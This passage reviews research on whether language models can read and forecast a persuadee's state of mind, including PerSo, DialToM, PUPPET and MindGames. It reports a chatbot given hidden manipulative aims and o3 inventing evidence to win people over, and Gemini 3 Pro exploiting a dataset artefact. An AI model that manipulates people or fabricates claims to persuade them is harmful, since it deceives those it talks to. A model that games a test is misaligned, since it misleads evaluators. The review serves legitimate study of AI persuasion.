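Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the correct answers from the hidden replies and wrote the wrong options. The three students checked a tenth of the data and rated the answers 4.8 out of 5 on average for belief and 4.5 for emotion. Gemini didn't come first on any of the questions it had written, so writing them probably didn't give it a large advantage.

A more serious concern is that these labels come from an onlooker. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside readers' labels with the emotions that the writers of posts had reported themselves. Agreement was low, with kappa between 0 and 0.45. Language models did better than human readers on most emotions, but their agreement with the writers was still low. Agreement was harder to reach in that study than in PerSo, because readers had to consider 27 emotions and "neutral" rather than four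 options. Even so, a forecast that matches PerSo's label may predict only the tone of the next message, though that is still useful to a persuader.

### Forecasting from the states alone

In another part of DialToM, Yadav and colleagues tested whether 14 models could predict what people would say next, given what one speaker believes, wants and feels. The model receives six statements about the speaker, such as "I will donate $1 to Save The Children", but none of the conversation. It then chooses which of four snippets of dialogue comes next in the conversation. One snippet comes from a real conversation between people, and GPT-4o wrote the other three.

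The table compares the two tasks on the charity conversations.

| Model | Recognising a state from the dialogue (%) | Choosing the continuation from the states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.9 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8 | 10.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 74.3 | 7.6 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can name a state of mind but can't use it to predict behaviour. As support, they cite two experts' scores on twenty items. A professional counsellor got all of them right, and one of the paper's co-authors got sixteen, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The items all came from counselling sessions, so the experts' scores aren't direct evidence about persuasion.

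Random guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores 10% must be drawn towards the wrong answers. The printed persuasion example suggests why. According to the profile, the persuadee wants to give half of a two-dollar payment to Save the Children, thinks it is a good cause and trusts the persuader. In what appears to be the real continuation, the persuadee remembers a childhood church group that collected coins for the charity. In one of the invented continuations, the persuadee finds it reassuring that the money is going somewhere meaningful. The invented continuation follows the profile more closely and nothing in the profile rules it out, so a model that picks the best match would probably choose it.

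The people who checked the items had similar trouble. On the charity conversations, their agreement score was 0.24 for the real continuation and at least 0.82 for each invented one. Yadav and colleagues discarded 116 of the 300 items after combining the verifiers' judgements. They regard the low agreement as a sign that the test is demanding, but it could equally mean that many different remarks could follow from six sentences about a person's state of mind.

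In a further test on 100 items from all three kinds of conversation, the models received the full conversation as well as the states. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 65.0%, but GPT-5 reached only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5 recognises 95% of people's states, so it would be odd if it were this bad at predicting how a conversation continues. It is at least as likely that it chose GPT-4o's tidy prose over the way people really type. PerSo avoids this problem because one model wrote all four options, and there Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 79.5% of beliefs correctly. Showing GPT-5 the four snippets without the states or the conversation would test this explanation. If it still picked the real one less than a quarter of the time, the cause would be the style of the snippets.

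Gemini 3 Pro's 87% shows that a model can do the task, but not necessarily by understanding people. One of the two printed excerpts of its reasoning includes the claim that, in datasets of this kind, the description of a mental state is usually an interpretation of the correct snippet. The model then looks for the snippet that the description echoes. This strategy can work on the test, but it wouldn't help predict Daniel's next remark, because that remark doesn't exist yet. When Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini's reasoning to Mistral 24B, with the answer letters masked, Mistral's score on the counselling items rose from 6% to 60%, while GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. They take this as evidence that Gemini's skill can be passed on. But reasoning that weighs every option reveals much of the answer even without the letters. Google withdrew this version of Gemini in March 2026, so other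 researchers can't rerun the test on it.

DialToM also shows how models describe a state of mind without options to choose from. Nine crowd workers wrote their own descriptions for 300 passages, and Gemini 3 Pro scored how well other models' descriptions matched them. The best model, Qwen3 235B, averaged 1.82 out of 3 for making the same basic claim as the workers, and GPT-5 averaged 1.78. A score of 2 means partial agreement, and 1 means the same topic but a different claim. The models usually pointed to the same evidence as the workers but described it more generally. Scores for shared wording were also low, but that matters less for free text.

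So a model that picks the right description 95% of the time may write one that only partly agrees with a human reader's. Ines needs the free-text field in Daniel's record, and filling it in is the harder task. It is difficult to say how low 1.8 is without a comparable score for two people.

### Comparison with what persuadees report

Only a few studies compare a model's prediction with the persuadee's own account. The closest is *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), whose PUPPET dataset contains conversations collected from 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and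 after the conversation.

Four models then read each transcript, the statement and the first rating, and predicted the second rating. The task is partly recognition, because the transcript includes what the person said. But people in such conversations rarely say how much their views have changed, so the model has to estimate it.

| Prediction | Correlation with the real change | Average error (points) |
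|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| No change for anyone | none | just under 16 |

Shen and colleagues fairly describe the correlations as moderate but genuine. The models could tell, to some degree, who had moved more and in which direction. The last row shows the error from predicting no change for anyone, which follows from their figures but isn't one of their baselines. Ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, so that prediction would be wrong by the same amount. GPT-4o's average error was a point and a half smaller, and the other three models' errors were about the same or slightly larger. Their root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large misses, were between 20 and 22 points, while the changes themselves had a standard deviation of about 22.

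A model can get the order right and still have errors this large if it misjudges the size of the changes. Researchers could correct some of that by using earlier conversations to rescale its predictions. Shen and colleagues stress that GPT-4o tends to predict too little change, and Llama and Gemini too much. These biases are between one and three points, so removing them would hardly affect the errors in predictions about individuals.

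Telling the models about each person's background and personality noticeably improved only DeepSeek's predictions. How manipulative a conversation looked also barely predicted how far the person's view moved. Of nine automated ratings taken from earlier work on deception and manipulation, only overall persuasiveness correlated reliably with the size of the change, at just 0.14. This is a reason to be cautious about studies in which outside judges rate how persuasive a reply seems. All four prediction models are now well behind the strongest models, and repeating the test with current ones would take little work because the conversations already exist.

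PUPPET can't show which remark changed someone's mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from MindGames, tracks this by having people rate a claim after every message from a GPT-5 persuader. Of the 84 people whose ratings the study grouped, 44 moved by an average of only 4 points out of 100 towards the persuader's side. The other 40 moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. Neither group follows the pattern of DailyPersuasion, so a model that had learned that pattern would predict too much change for the first group and get the timing wrong for the second.

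Moore and colleagues came close to testing forecasts of individuals. They had three simulated persuadees, built on language models, start from a real person's beliefs on one topic, then compared their final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The average errors were between 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using another real person as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. The simulators therefore predicted about as well as a stranger with similar starting beliefs would, which isn't very well. They also never saw the real person's replies, which Ines would have.

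In one case, an ordinary language model told to play the persuadee changed its belief by 89 points when the persuader only restated its position every turn, but by less than one point when GPT-5 gave actual arguments. A persuader that role-plays Daniel to predict his reaction could therefore wrongly conclude that repetition is the best tactic. The simulator that resisted repetition kept an explicit network of related beliefs and updated it by rule after each message.

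The ratings people gave after every message could be used to test belief tracking directly. A researcher could show a model each conversation up to a given message, ask it to estimate the persuadee's current rating, and compare the estimate with the real one. Moore and colleagues instead used the ratings to build and check simulators. They acknowledge that asking for a rating after every message may make people hold to their earlier answers.

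Even if a model could match someone's rating, it would still need to ask them. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of inferring young people's mental health from their social media conversations, argues that some states depend partly on how the person sees their own experience. For these states, a system should separate what it observed from what it inferred and defer to the person. Whether Daniel finds an argument convincing is one such state, though his answer won't be perfectly reliable either.

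### How sure the other person is

If Daniel is only half sure that his taxes can't wait, that would be a good belief for Ines to challenge. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) tested whether models can estimate how strongly someone holds an attitude. The study used ratings that people gave after a conversation, such as how much they liked a stranger or how satisfied they were with a negotiated deal, and converted them to probabilities. In a third collection, of booking conversations, outside readers supplied the ratings. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3.

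The score is the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average scores 0%, and a negative score means the predictions were worse than that. The models' raw answers averaged −370%. After the researchers used 100 conversations to fit a straight line from the models' answers to the real values, the average rose to 1.5% and the best result to 7.5%. The raw answers contained a little information but were on a badly wrong scale, much like the predictions in PUPPET.

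The negotiations are the same campsite conversations that Chan and colleagues used to build their benchmark. GPT-4 could name the negotiators' priorities from these conversations more than half the time, but GPT-4o's predictions explained only 3.7% of the variation in their reported satisfaction. Sicilia and Alikhani point out that people may hide their satisfaction to get a better deal.

People did poorly as well. After the conversations between strangers, each person also guessed how much the other liked them. Even after the same rescaling, these guesses explained only 2.7% of the variation, compared with an average of 0.5% for the models. The people had taken part in the conversation and seen the other person's face, while the models read only part of the transcript. Some of what a persuader would like to know may not show in what people say and do over a few minutes.

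### Whether a model knows when its forecast is weak

A forecast that is often wrong can still be useful if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. No published study seems to have tested whether models are well calibrated in this way about a persuadee's beliefs or desires. PerSo's models answered with a single letter and PUPPET's with a single number, so neither test recorded the models' confidence.

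Earlier work covers outcomes that are easier to check. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024) tested how well models express uncertainty about the outcome of a conversation, such as whether a negotiation will end in a deal or an online discussion in a quarrel. Sicilia and Alikhani note that language models had improved on a constant guess by at most about 10% in forecasting tasks of this sort. A change of belief that the persuadee never mentions is harder to predict than a public outcome like a deal, and harder to learn from afterwards.

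*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that, on subjects other than persuasion, current models are overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If this carries over to persuasion, a model would be underconfident when a person says outright that they are worried about their taxes, and overconfident when it guesses at an objection they haven't voiced. A model that asked questions only when its confidence was low would then skip questions about unvoiced objections, where it most needs to ask.

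PerSo could be used to test this quickly. A researcher could ask each model for a probability for every option and check how well calibrated those probabilities are. The emotion question would be the most revealing of the three, because a well-calibrated model that gets 59% right should be only 59% confident on average.

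## Live persuasion games with a hidden state of mind

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would ask for information it lacks, which a finished transcript can't show. In the game it used, MindGames, a persuader can seldom win without finding out what the persuadee knows and values.

### One game of MindGames

The players discuss three proposals, each of which can raise, lower or have no effect on each of three attributes. The persuader knows all nine effects and has eight messages to win the persuadee over to a particular proposal. The persuadee knows only five of the effects.

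In the game below, the proposals are policies on language models, and the persuader has to win support for A. The persuadee likes safety, development speed and public trust equally. (The four unknown effects come from an example in the 2026 follow-up study. The other five are filled in here to complete the game.)

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 (unknown) | +1 |
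| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) |
| C | −1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 |

The persuadee adds up the effects it knows about and chooses the proposal with the highest total.

| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four unknown effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

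The first disclosure only brings A level with C, and the persuadee keeps its earlier choice in a tie, but the second disclosure breaks the tie. A persuader who then mentions both of B's benefits loses the game and can't recover, because the persuadee has nothing left to learn.

The persuadee's values determine which two disclosures the persuader needs to win. If this persuadee disliked speed, the first disclosure would count against A. In one condition, the persuader sees the persuadee's values and the five effects the persuadee knows, and can win with a single message. In the other, the persuader sees neither and has to ask about them.

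The first persuadee was the truthful but unforthcoming bot described earlier. GPT-4o read each message and picked out any disclosures and questions, and a program replied from a script. A persuader who disclosed n effects at random, possibly repeating some, would win with this probability:

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of never mentioning either of the two harmful facts, which here are B's benefits. The bracket is the chance of then mentioning both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% with six disclosures, and Moore and colleagues set a threshold of 10% to be generous. But the formula assumes that mentioning either harmful fact loses the game. In the game above, one of them only brings B level with A, and a bot that has already switched to A will stay there. Counting those wins raises the figure for six disclosures to about 12%, which is above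 the threshold.

### Results against the bot

In 2026 Moore and colleagues tested o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, and compared it with the people from the first study. The table gives the percentage of games won, each based on about 200 games.

| Persuader | State hidden | State shown |
|---|---|---|
| 124 people | 29 | 22 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | probably 18 | 78 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 6 | 65 |

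People won about as often whether or not they could see the persuadee's state. The seven-point difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The two groups also weren't recruited at the same time, because an error led the researchers to rerun the condition that showed the state. Surprisingly, people won only 22% of games with everything they needed on the screen. The game involves up to seventeen pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't fully understand the instructions. Some participants never won, while others won every game they played.

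The reasoning models did much better than people when they could see the persuadee's state. DeepSeek-R1 won about 70% of these games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won at most 20%. When the state was hidden, o3 did no better than a persuader disclosing information at random.

The 2025 text implies three different scores for o1-preview when the state of mind is hidden. It puts the model 11 points below people's 29%, which gives 18%. It also reports a gain of 68 points when the state of mind is shown, which gives 10%, and elsewhere lists a default score of 20%. The significance tests fit 18% better than 10%. With 200 games on each side, a gap between 29% and 18% should produce a z-score (the difference measured in standard errors) of about 2.6, and a gap between 29% and 10% about 4.6. The reported value is 2.75. The test comparing hidden with shown also fits 18% better, so "68" is probably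 a slip for 60, and 20% is probably a rounded figure.

The 18% figure for o1-preview doesn't fit well with the reported test, in which the model was not significantly above the 10% threshold. In 200 games, 18% would normally be significantly above 10%, unless the results varied a lot between the five topics. *Mind Games*, the team's own summary of the project, describes the model's hidden-state performance as decent, which also suggests more than 10%. If 18% is right, o3 did worse than o1-preview, although the 2026 paper presents o3's failure as a replication.

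### Asking too late

The results for o1-preview may largely reflect how rarely it asked questions, but o3 asked quite a lot. With the state hidden, o3 averaged 4.7 questions per game about what the bot knew or valued, compared with 6.1 for people. It differed more from people in its disclosures, making 5.3 per game to their 2.5.

This went wrong in one of o3's printed games. Its first message disclosed that A would raise both speed and trust, that B would lower speed and that C would lower trust. It didn't check whether the bot liked speed and trust until its fourth message. The bot disliked both, so all four disclosures had counted against A. After learning that the bot also disliked safety, o3 claimed that the effect on safety was about three times as large as the others. o3 had made this up, since the game specifies only whether an effect is an increase or a decrease, and the bot ignored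 it. Ines would make a similar mistake if she spent three messages praising the swimming before finding out that Daniel hates cold water.

The first study found the same habit in o1-preview. Its opening message disclosed an average of 2.3 effects, while people's disclosed 0.5. People asked about everything the bot knew and valued in about 40% of games, whereas no model did so in more than 23%. (These figures include questions such as "What is your top choice?", which draw on both knowledge and values. Without them, everyone's figures fall substantially.)

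People also benefited from exchanging more messages. None had won after one message, but 20% had won by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models' success rates were about the same after one message as after eight. In about an eighth of the games where the persuadee's state was hidden, o1-preview disclosed so much information that it could no longer win. This almost never happened when it could see the persuadee's state.

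### Four changes to the instructions

To find out why the models failed, Moore and colleagues changed the hidden-state game in four ways and ran 20 games per model with each version.

The first version removed references to mental states and made the persuader a scientist who wanted an automated system to approve an experiment with rare metals. The second added a hint that the persuader might ask what the other player knew and liked. Neither version helped o1-preview win more often, although both made it somewhat more likely to ask about the persuadee's full state.

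The third version included one complete winning game in the prompt. The example had the same topic as the new game but different values and effects. Its scripted persuader asked about everything first, then disclosed only what was necessary. With this example, o1-preview won 60% of its games.

In the fourth version, the persuader filled in a JSON record instead of writing a message. The record had separate fields for asking about the persuadee's values, knowledge and preferred proposal, and for disclosing effects. o1-preview won 80% of its games, about as often as when it could see the persuadee's state.

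These percentages are 12 and 16 wins out of 20, with 95% confidence intervals of about 36% to 81% and 56% to 94%. Both improvements on 18% are therefore very probably real, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The cause of the improvements is less clear. The example game shows the persuader both asking first and disclosing little. The JSON version's instructions let the persuader ask and disclose in the same turn, although it is often described as forcing a choice between them. This version also reminds the model on every turn that it can ask questions, explains what each kind of question will reveal, returns the answers as exact numbers, and does not rely on GPT-4o to interpret the messages. Any of these could have helped, and the JSON format itself may also have affected the model's answers.

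Even so, o1-preview could use the persuadee's answers once prompted to get them. Every version made GPT-4o and the Llama models ask more often, in some cases in every game, but they won no more often. They had also done badly when the game showed them the persuadee's state of mind, so knowing what the persuadee wanted helped them little. Finding out a state of mind and working out what follows from it are therefore separate abilities, and a model can have only one of them.

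DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to explain. The model could use the persuadee's state when shown it, but neither the hint nor the example game made it ask more questions or win more often, and only the JSON version did. A general suggestion to ask questions may be too weak to change how some models open a persuasive conversation.

### People as persuadees

A persuader can't charm the bot or change its values. To see whether o3's weakness mattered with people, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with human persuadees. In the first, they gave each persuadee a set of values to act on and paid them a dollar for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the second, persuadees used their own values, which the researchers estimated by asking them in a survey whether they wanted each attribute to increase or decrease.

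The table shows the percentage of games in which the persuadee chose the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets.

| Persuadee | Persuader | State hidden | State shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with assigned values | People | 34 (44) | 35 (62) |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51 (43) | 66 (35) |
| Person with own values | People | 37 (57) | 54 (48) |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43 (23) | 94 (18) |

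With the state hidden, o3 lost nearly every game against the bot but won about half against people. Its percentages were higher than the human persuaders' in all four comparisons. The paper's abstract says that it outperformed them "across all conditions", but the evidence for that claim is uneven.

The samples are small (the 94% win rate is 17 wins in 18 games) because the researchers had to leave out more than half of the games. In the experiment with assigned values, they collected 413 games, then dropped 47 that were unfinished and 182 in which the persuadee's choice before the conversation didn't fit the assigned values. In the experiment with people's own values, they collected 422 and dropped 52 and then 224 for the same reasons. The second step removed 72% of o3's completed games with the state hidden and 78% of those with it shown, compared with 45% and 52% for human persuaders.

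Excluding these games is reasonable because the persuader's task makes sense only if the persuadee starts out preferring a different proposal. But when a person's choice doesn't match the survey, the survey may be wrong. The remaining people have preferences that fit a simple sum of likes and dislikes, so they may be easier to read than Daniel. Putting the excluded games back is also a problem because some of those persuadees may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start.

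Moore and colleagues report the tests with and without Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard because each of these experiments tested seven hypotheses. The table gives p-values, and a difference conventionally counts as significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, excluded games put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, hidden: o3 against people | 0.103 | 0.411 | 0.192 |
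| Assigned values, shown: o3 against people | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Own values, hidden: o3 against people | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.028 |
| Own values, shown: o3 against people | 0.013 | 0.051 | below 0.001 |
| Own values: o3 shown against o3 hidden | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.381 |
| Own values: seeing the state helps o3 more than people | 0.043 | 0.129 | 0.514 |

The only difference that is significant in every column is that o3 was more persuasive than people when both could see the state of a persuadee with assigned values. The same comparison with persuadees' own values just misses significance after correction, but the larger sample supports it strongly. With the state hidden, the planned analysis shows no reliable difference between o3 and people in either experiment. This is still very different from the games against the bot, which people won nearly five times as often as o3.

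All the persuaders did far better than the 7.5% that Moore and colleagues use as chance in these experiments, but that figure comes from disclosing facts at random to the bot. A human persuadee sees three proposals, hears one of them praised for several minutes, and is told to listen to the other player. Some would probably switch to that proposal whatever the persuader said. A group of persuaders who used the same fixed message with everyone would be a better baseline.

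### Winning without the right facts

Both kinds of persuader asked far fewer questions when the persuadee was a person. The table shows the average number of questions and disclosures per game in games where the persuadee's state of mind was hidden.

| Persuadee | People: questions | People: disclosures | o3: questions | o3: disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Person with assigned values | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
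| Person with own values | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Against people with assigned values, o3 won half its games while asking fewer than one question every two games, partly because people volunteer information. For example, a persuadee who asks which option does most for the environment reveals a value unprompted. This makes the hidden condition more like the shown one, in which o3 already had the advantage.

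But the same messages would rarely have won over the bot, which suggests that volunteered information did not simply lead persuaders to the right two facts. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden-state games with assigned values, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. In the actual games, o3 won 51% and people won 34%. With people's own values, across hidden and shown games combined, o3 won 66% and would have won 12% against the bot.

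Ties account for some of the gap. When two proposals are equally good, the bot stays with its first choice, whereas a person may switch to be agreeable. In the experiment with assigned values, the person and the bot made the same choice in 61% of games. In another 20% their choices differed but were equally good for the persuadee, and in the remaining 19% the person's choice was better, so people never chose worse than the bot.

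When persuadees used their own values, the persuader could also try to change what they cared about or supply new reasons. In one printed conversation about ocean energy, from the condition that showed o3 the survey answers, the persuadee says that the health of the oceans matters most. o3 replies that reefs around B's turbines would raise local biodiversity by at least 20%. This responds directly to the persuadee's concern, but o3 invented the evidence, as the game contains no reefs or percentages. o3's low number of questions therefore doesn't show that it ignored what people wanted.

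Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, but their supplementary analysis gives this little support. After controlling for persuader and condition, the number of different facts disclosed didn't predict success in either experiment, and when values were assigned, longer messages were associated with less success. Style may matter more than the amount of information. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, where people rated a claim after every message, the researchers also labelled persuaders' messages as appeals to logic, emotion or credibility, and found that people were susceptible to such rhetorical strategies.

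### Competing explanations of o3's failure

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people without planning over their mental states. They think people can use a causal model of the persuadee, notice what is missing from it and ask, while o3 relies on associations, such as one between a listed preference and a matching argument. These associations work when the preference is shown or when a familiar argument happens to succeed. They take above-chance success when the persuadee's mental state is hidden as the sign of a causal model, and o3 did no better than chance in that condition.

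Human persuaders complicate this argument. They won 29% of hidden-state games against the bot, but only 2% of the conversations in which they persuaded people would have persuaded the bot. Moore and colleagues infer that people think carefully about what others believe and want only when they have to, because it takes effort. That seems reasonable, and it means a persuader's success with people is poor evidence for or against the ability to infer a partner's beliefs and desires.

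The evidence against o3 therefore comes from the games with the bot, and the authors concede that their results there don't identify a single cause. o3 may be limited in planning over several steps, in memory or in keeping track of who knows what. It reached 65% when it was shown the state, so a general weakness in calculation is unlikely. o1-preview, a similar model, reached 80% with the JSON record, which shows that it could keep track of the answers over a conversation. Neither result shows that o3 could decide on its own which questions to ask first, and it may have failed at that step.

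The bot's manner may also cause some of o3's trouble. It gives canned replies, volunteers no information and repeats the persuader's statements back, which is unlike almost any conversation a language model learns from. A persuader used to helpful partners might reasonably expect an objection to reveal what the other side wants. People did better with the same bot, but they may adapt faster to an odd partner. Testing o3 against a bot that volunteers one value in its first reply would show how much of the trouble comes from the bot's manner.

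GPT-4o's mistakes in labeling the messages could also have prevented some wins. One person checked its labels on 74 of the 9,088 messages from all three experiments. GPT-4o missed the disclosures in 8 of the 34 messages that contained any, and the questions in 3 of 17. If a persuader stated the two winning facts in separate messages, and misses were independent, the bot would register both only about 58% of the time. These misses must have lowered scores against the bot, and they would also make the 2% figures for the human conversations too low. But GPT-4o also labeled o3's messages when o3 won 65% of its games, so misread disclosures can't explain the drop to 6%. Misread questions matter more in the hidden condition, but a persuader with eight messages can ask again. The audit is too small to show whether GPT-4o made more mistakes on o3's dense messages than on people's short ones.

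The four changed versions of the game seem to be the best evidence on which explanation is right, at least for o1-preview. If o1-preview had no usable model of the persuadee, one example or a list of possible moves should not have raised its success rate to 60% or 80%. It seems more likely that o1-preview could carry out the plan but did not come up with it without help. A defender of the stronger reading could reply that coming up with the plan unaided is the ability in question, since people received the same instructions and no example. Moore and colleagues have not published results from these versions for o3, so we don't know whether the same help would work for that model.

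### Models after o3

No published study appears to have run MindGames on a model newer than o3, which is more than a year and a half old. Several later tests partly overlap with MindGames.

The closest study is *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), in which models had to change what someone believed without talking to them. A model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It does this by moving people and objects between rooms, so that Liam sees Ava arrive but not leave. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved, and asked the model who believed what. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

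| Model | Produced the beliefs (%) | Answered every question about them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 84 |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. The other three models answered questions about beliefs slightly better than GPT-5 but were much worse at bringing those beliefs about, so scores on those questions would have been a poor guide to which model could act on its understanding.

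This result is some evidence that current models can plan changes in what others believe, but it doesn't show that they would do well in MindGames when the state of mind is hidden. In Slater and colleagues' task, the characters have no desires and go wherever the model sends them, and the model can follow what each one has seen, so it doesn't need to ask them anything. GPT-5's results also varied more than people's did between settings, such as a hotel and a military base.

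A newer persuasion game, in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), does hide the persuadee's state by giving each persuadee a secret reason for resisting. For example, one holds a firm belief and wants evidence, while another resents pressure and responds better to a choice. The persuader sees only the conversation, which lasts up to ten turns. Of five models used without special training, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best won full agreement in 25.8% of 120 scenarios. Outright refusals were uncommon for every persuader (between 4% and 11%), and the persuaders differed mainly in how many conversations ended without a decision.

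Liu and colleagues' main comparison has no condition in which the persuader sees the secret profile, so these scores don't show whether a persuader failed to find out the persuadee's reason or failed to use it. Adding that condition would make the game similar to MindGames. The persuadee is also a language model, Qwen3-14B, following written rules about when to give in, so a persuader that does well may have learned what persuades Qwen.

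Outside persuasion, newer models still have trouble asking useful questions. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping assistants that help customers work out what they want. No model recovered more than 54% of a customer's preferences, even when it used all the available turns. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked customers to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly. This failure differs from o3's because GPT-5.2 did ask questions, but it learned nothing new from these.

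*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When* (2026) tested a blunter remedy on logic puzzles with missing information. If a model tried to answer before asking a set number of questions, the program rejected the answer and prompted it to ask again. Models then asked more questions than required, so the rule seems to have changed how they approached the task as well as delaying their answers. A program could easily apply the same rule in MindGames by blocking every disclosure until the persuader had asked about all three values, while still letting the model choose what to disclose. If o3 or a newer model then won about as often as it does when shown the hidden state of mind, its problem in the original game would be the timing of its questions.

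## Experiments with wording and answer format

A researcher can ask a model how likely Daniel is to go to the lake, whether he now favors the idea, or which of three words describes him best. The model can answer with a letter or a JSON record. Daniel's words are the same in every case, so if the model's prediction about him changes, it depends partly on how the question was asked. Ines could then choose her next argument because of the prompt's wording.

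### Counting the answers that change

In these experiments, a researcher holds the dialogue fixed, changes one surface feature of the prompt, and compares the model's answers to each question under the two versions. The feature could be the wording of the question, the label words, the order of the options, the speakers' names or the form of the answer.

A change in wording can affect a model's answers without changing its accuracy score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under each of two wordings and gets 70 right each time, but only 61 questions are answered correctly under both. Then 18 questions are answered correctly under only one wording, nine for each.

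| | Right under wording B | Wrong under wording B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under wording A | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Wrong under wording A | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Eighteen answers switch between right and wrong, while accuracy stays at 70%. More answers may have changed, because the model could have swapped one wrong option for another on the 21 questions it got wrong both times.

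A model that often guesses would produce a similar table. If it answers correctly for 60 of the persuadees every time and picks at random from four options for the other 40, it will get about ten of those 40 right and score about 70. Each guessed question has a 3 in 8 chance of being right once and wrong once (2 × 1/4 × 3/4), so about 15 answers would switch, which is close to the 18 observed.

Answers can also change between runs of the same prompt, and often do at the temperature of 0.7 that Yu and colleagues used for PersuasiveToM. The researcher should therefore run wording A twice to measure this variation. If those two runs disagree on 15 questions, wording B accounts for only about three of the 18 switches.

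### Tests on persuasion and negotiation dialogues

Few studies have directly tested the effects of wording and answer format. Two studies of persuasion or negotiation dialogues come close, but no published study seems to have paraphrased a benchmark's questions about a persuadee and counted how many answers changed.

In the negotiation benchmark by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 62.8%, 40.0% or 20.1% on desires, depending on how the question asked for a negotiator's ranking. At least 22.8% of its answers must have changed between the first two versions, and at least 42.7% between the first and the last, because accuracy can't shift by more than the share of answers that change. The belief question would also be worth testing with a plain paraphrase, since the printed version is barely grammatical. It asks for the "preference for items" that one agent "thinks" the other agent "is". GPT-4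 scored five points lower on beliefs than on desires, and the wording could explain some of that gap.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses exchanges from the forum ChangeMyView. A model read a poster's view and one reply, with identifying details removed, and judged whether the reply had changed the poster's mind. The prompt either left the forum unnamed or named it and explained how posters award a delta to replies that change their view. The comparison was meant to show whether the model remembered the threads from its training, but it also tests whether the prompt's framing affects the model's judgments.

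When the forum was not named, the model was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right about 69.4% of the replies that had changed nothing and 37.9% of the replies that had worked. The paper attributes this difference to a general tendency to answer "no change". Correcting that tendency would not have helped much, because the model answered "changed" nearly as often for unsuccessful replies (31%) as for successful ones (38%).

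Asking the model which of two replies won, as Zamani and colleagues did, removes this leaning because the model has to pick one. Qwen3.5-397B scored 76% on that task. The two scores come from different models and threads, so they don't show how much the form of the question matters, but a researcher could easily test both questions on one model.

The rest of the evidence comes from short stories, a word game, mathematics and science questions. Applying it to persuadees is an extrapolation.

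The closest of these tests is in *MuSeToM* (2026), where a model reads a story and says whether an event changed one of the main character's beliefs. The researchers tried two wordings of the question, each with and without a third option for insufficient information. Some stories were "hard negatives", which look like belief change but aren't labelled as such. The table shows how often models answered "changed" under the original wording.

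| Story | Yes or no only (%) | With "insufficient information" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief changed | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| Hard negative | 41.7 | 35.0 |

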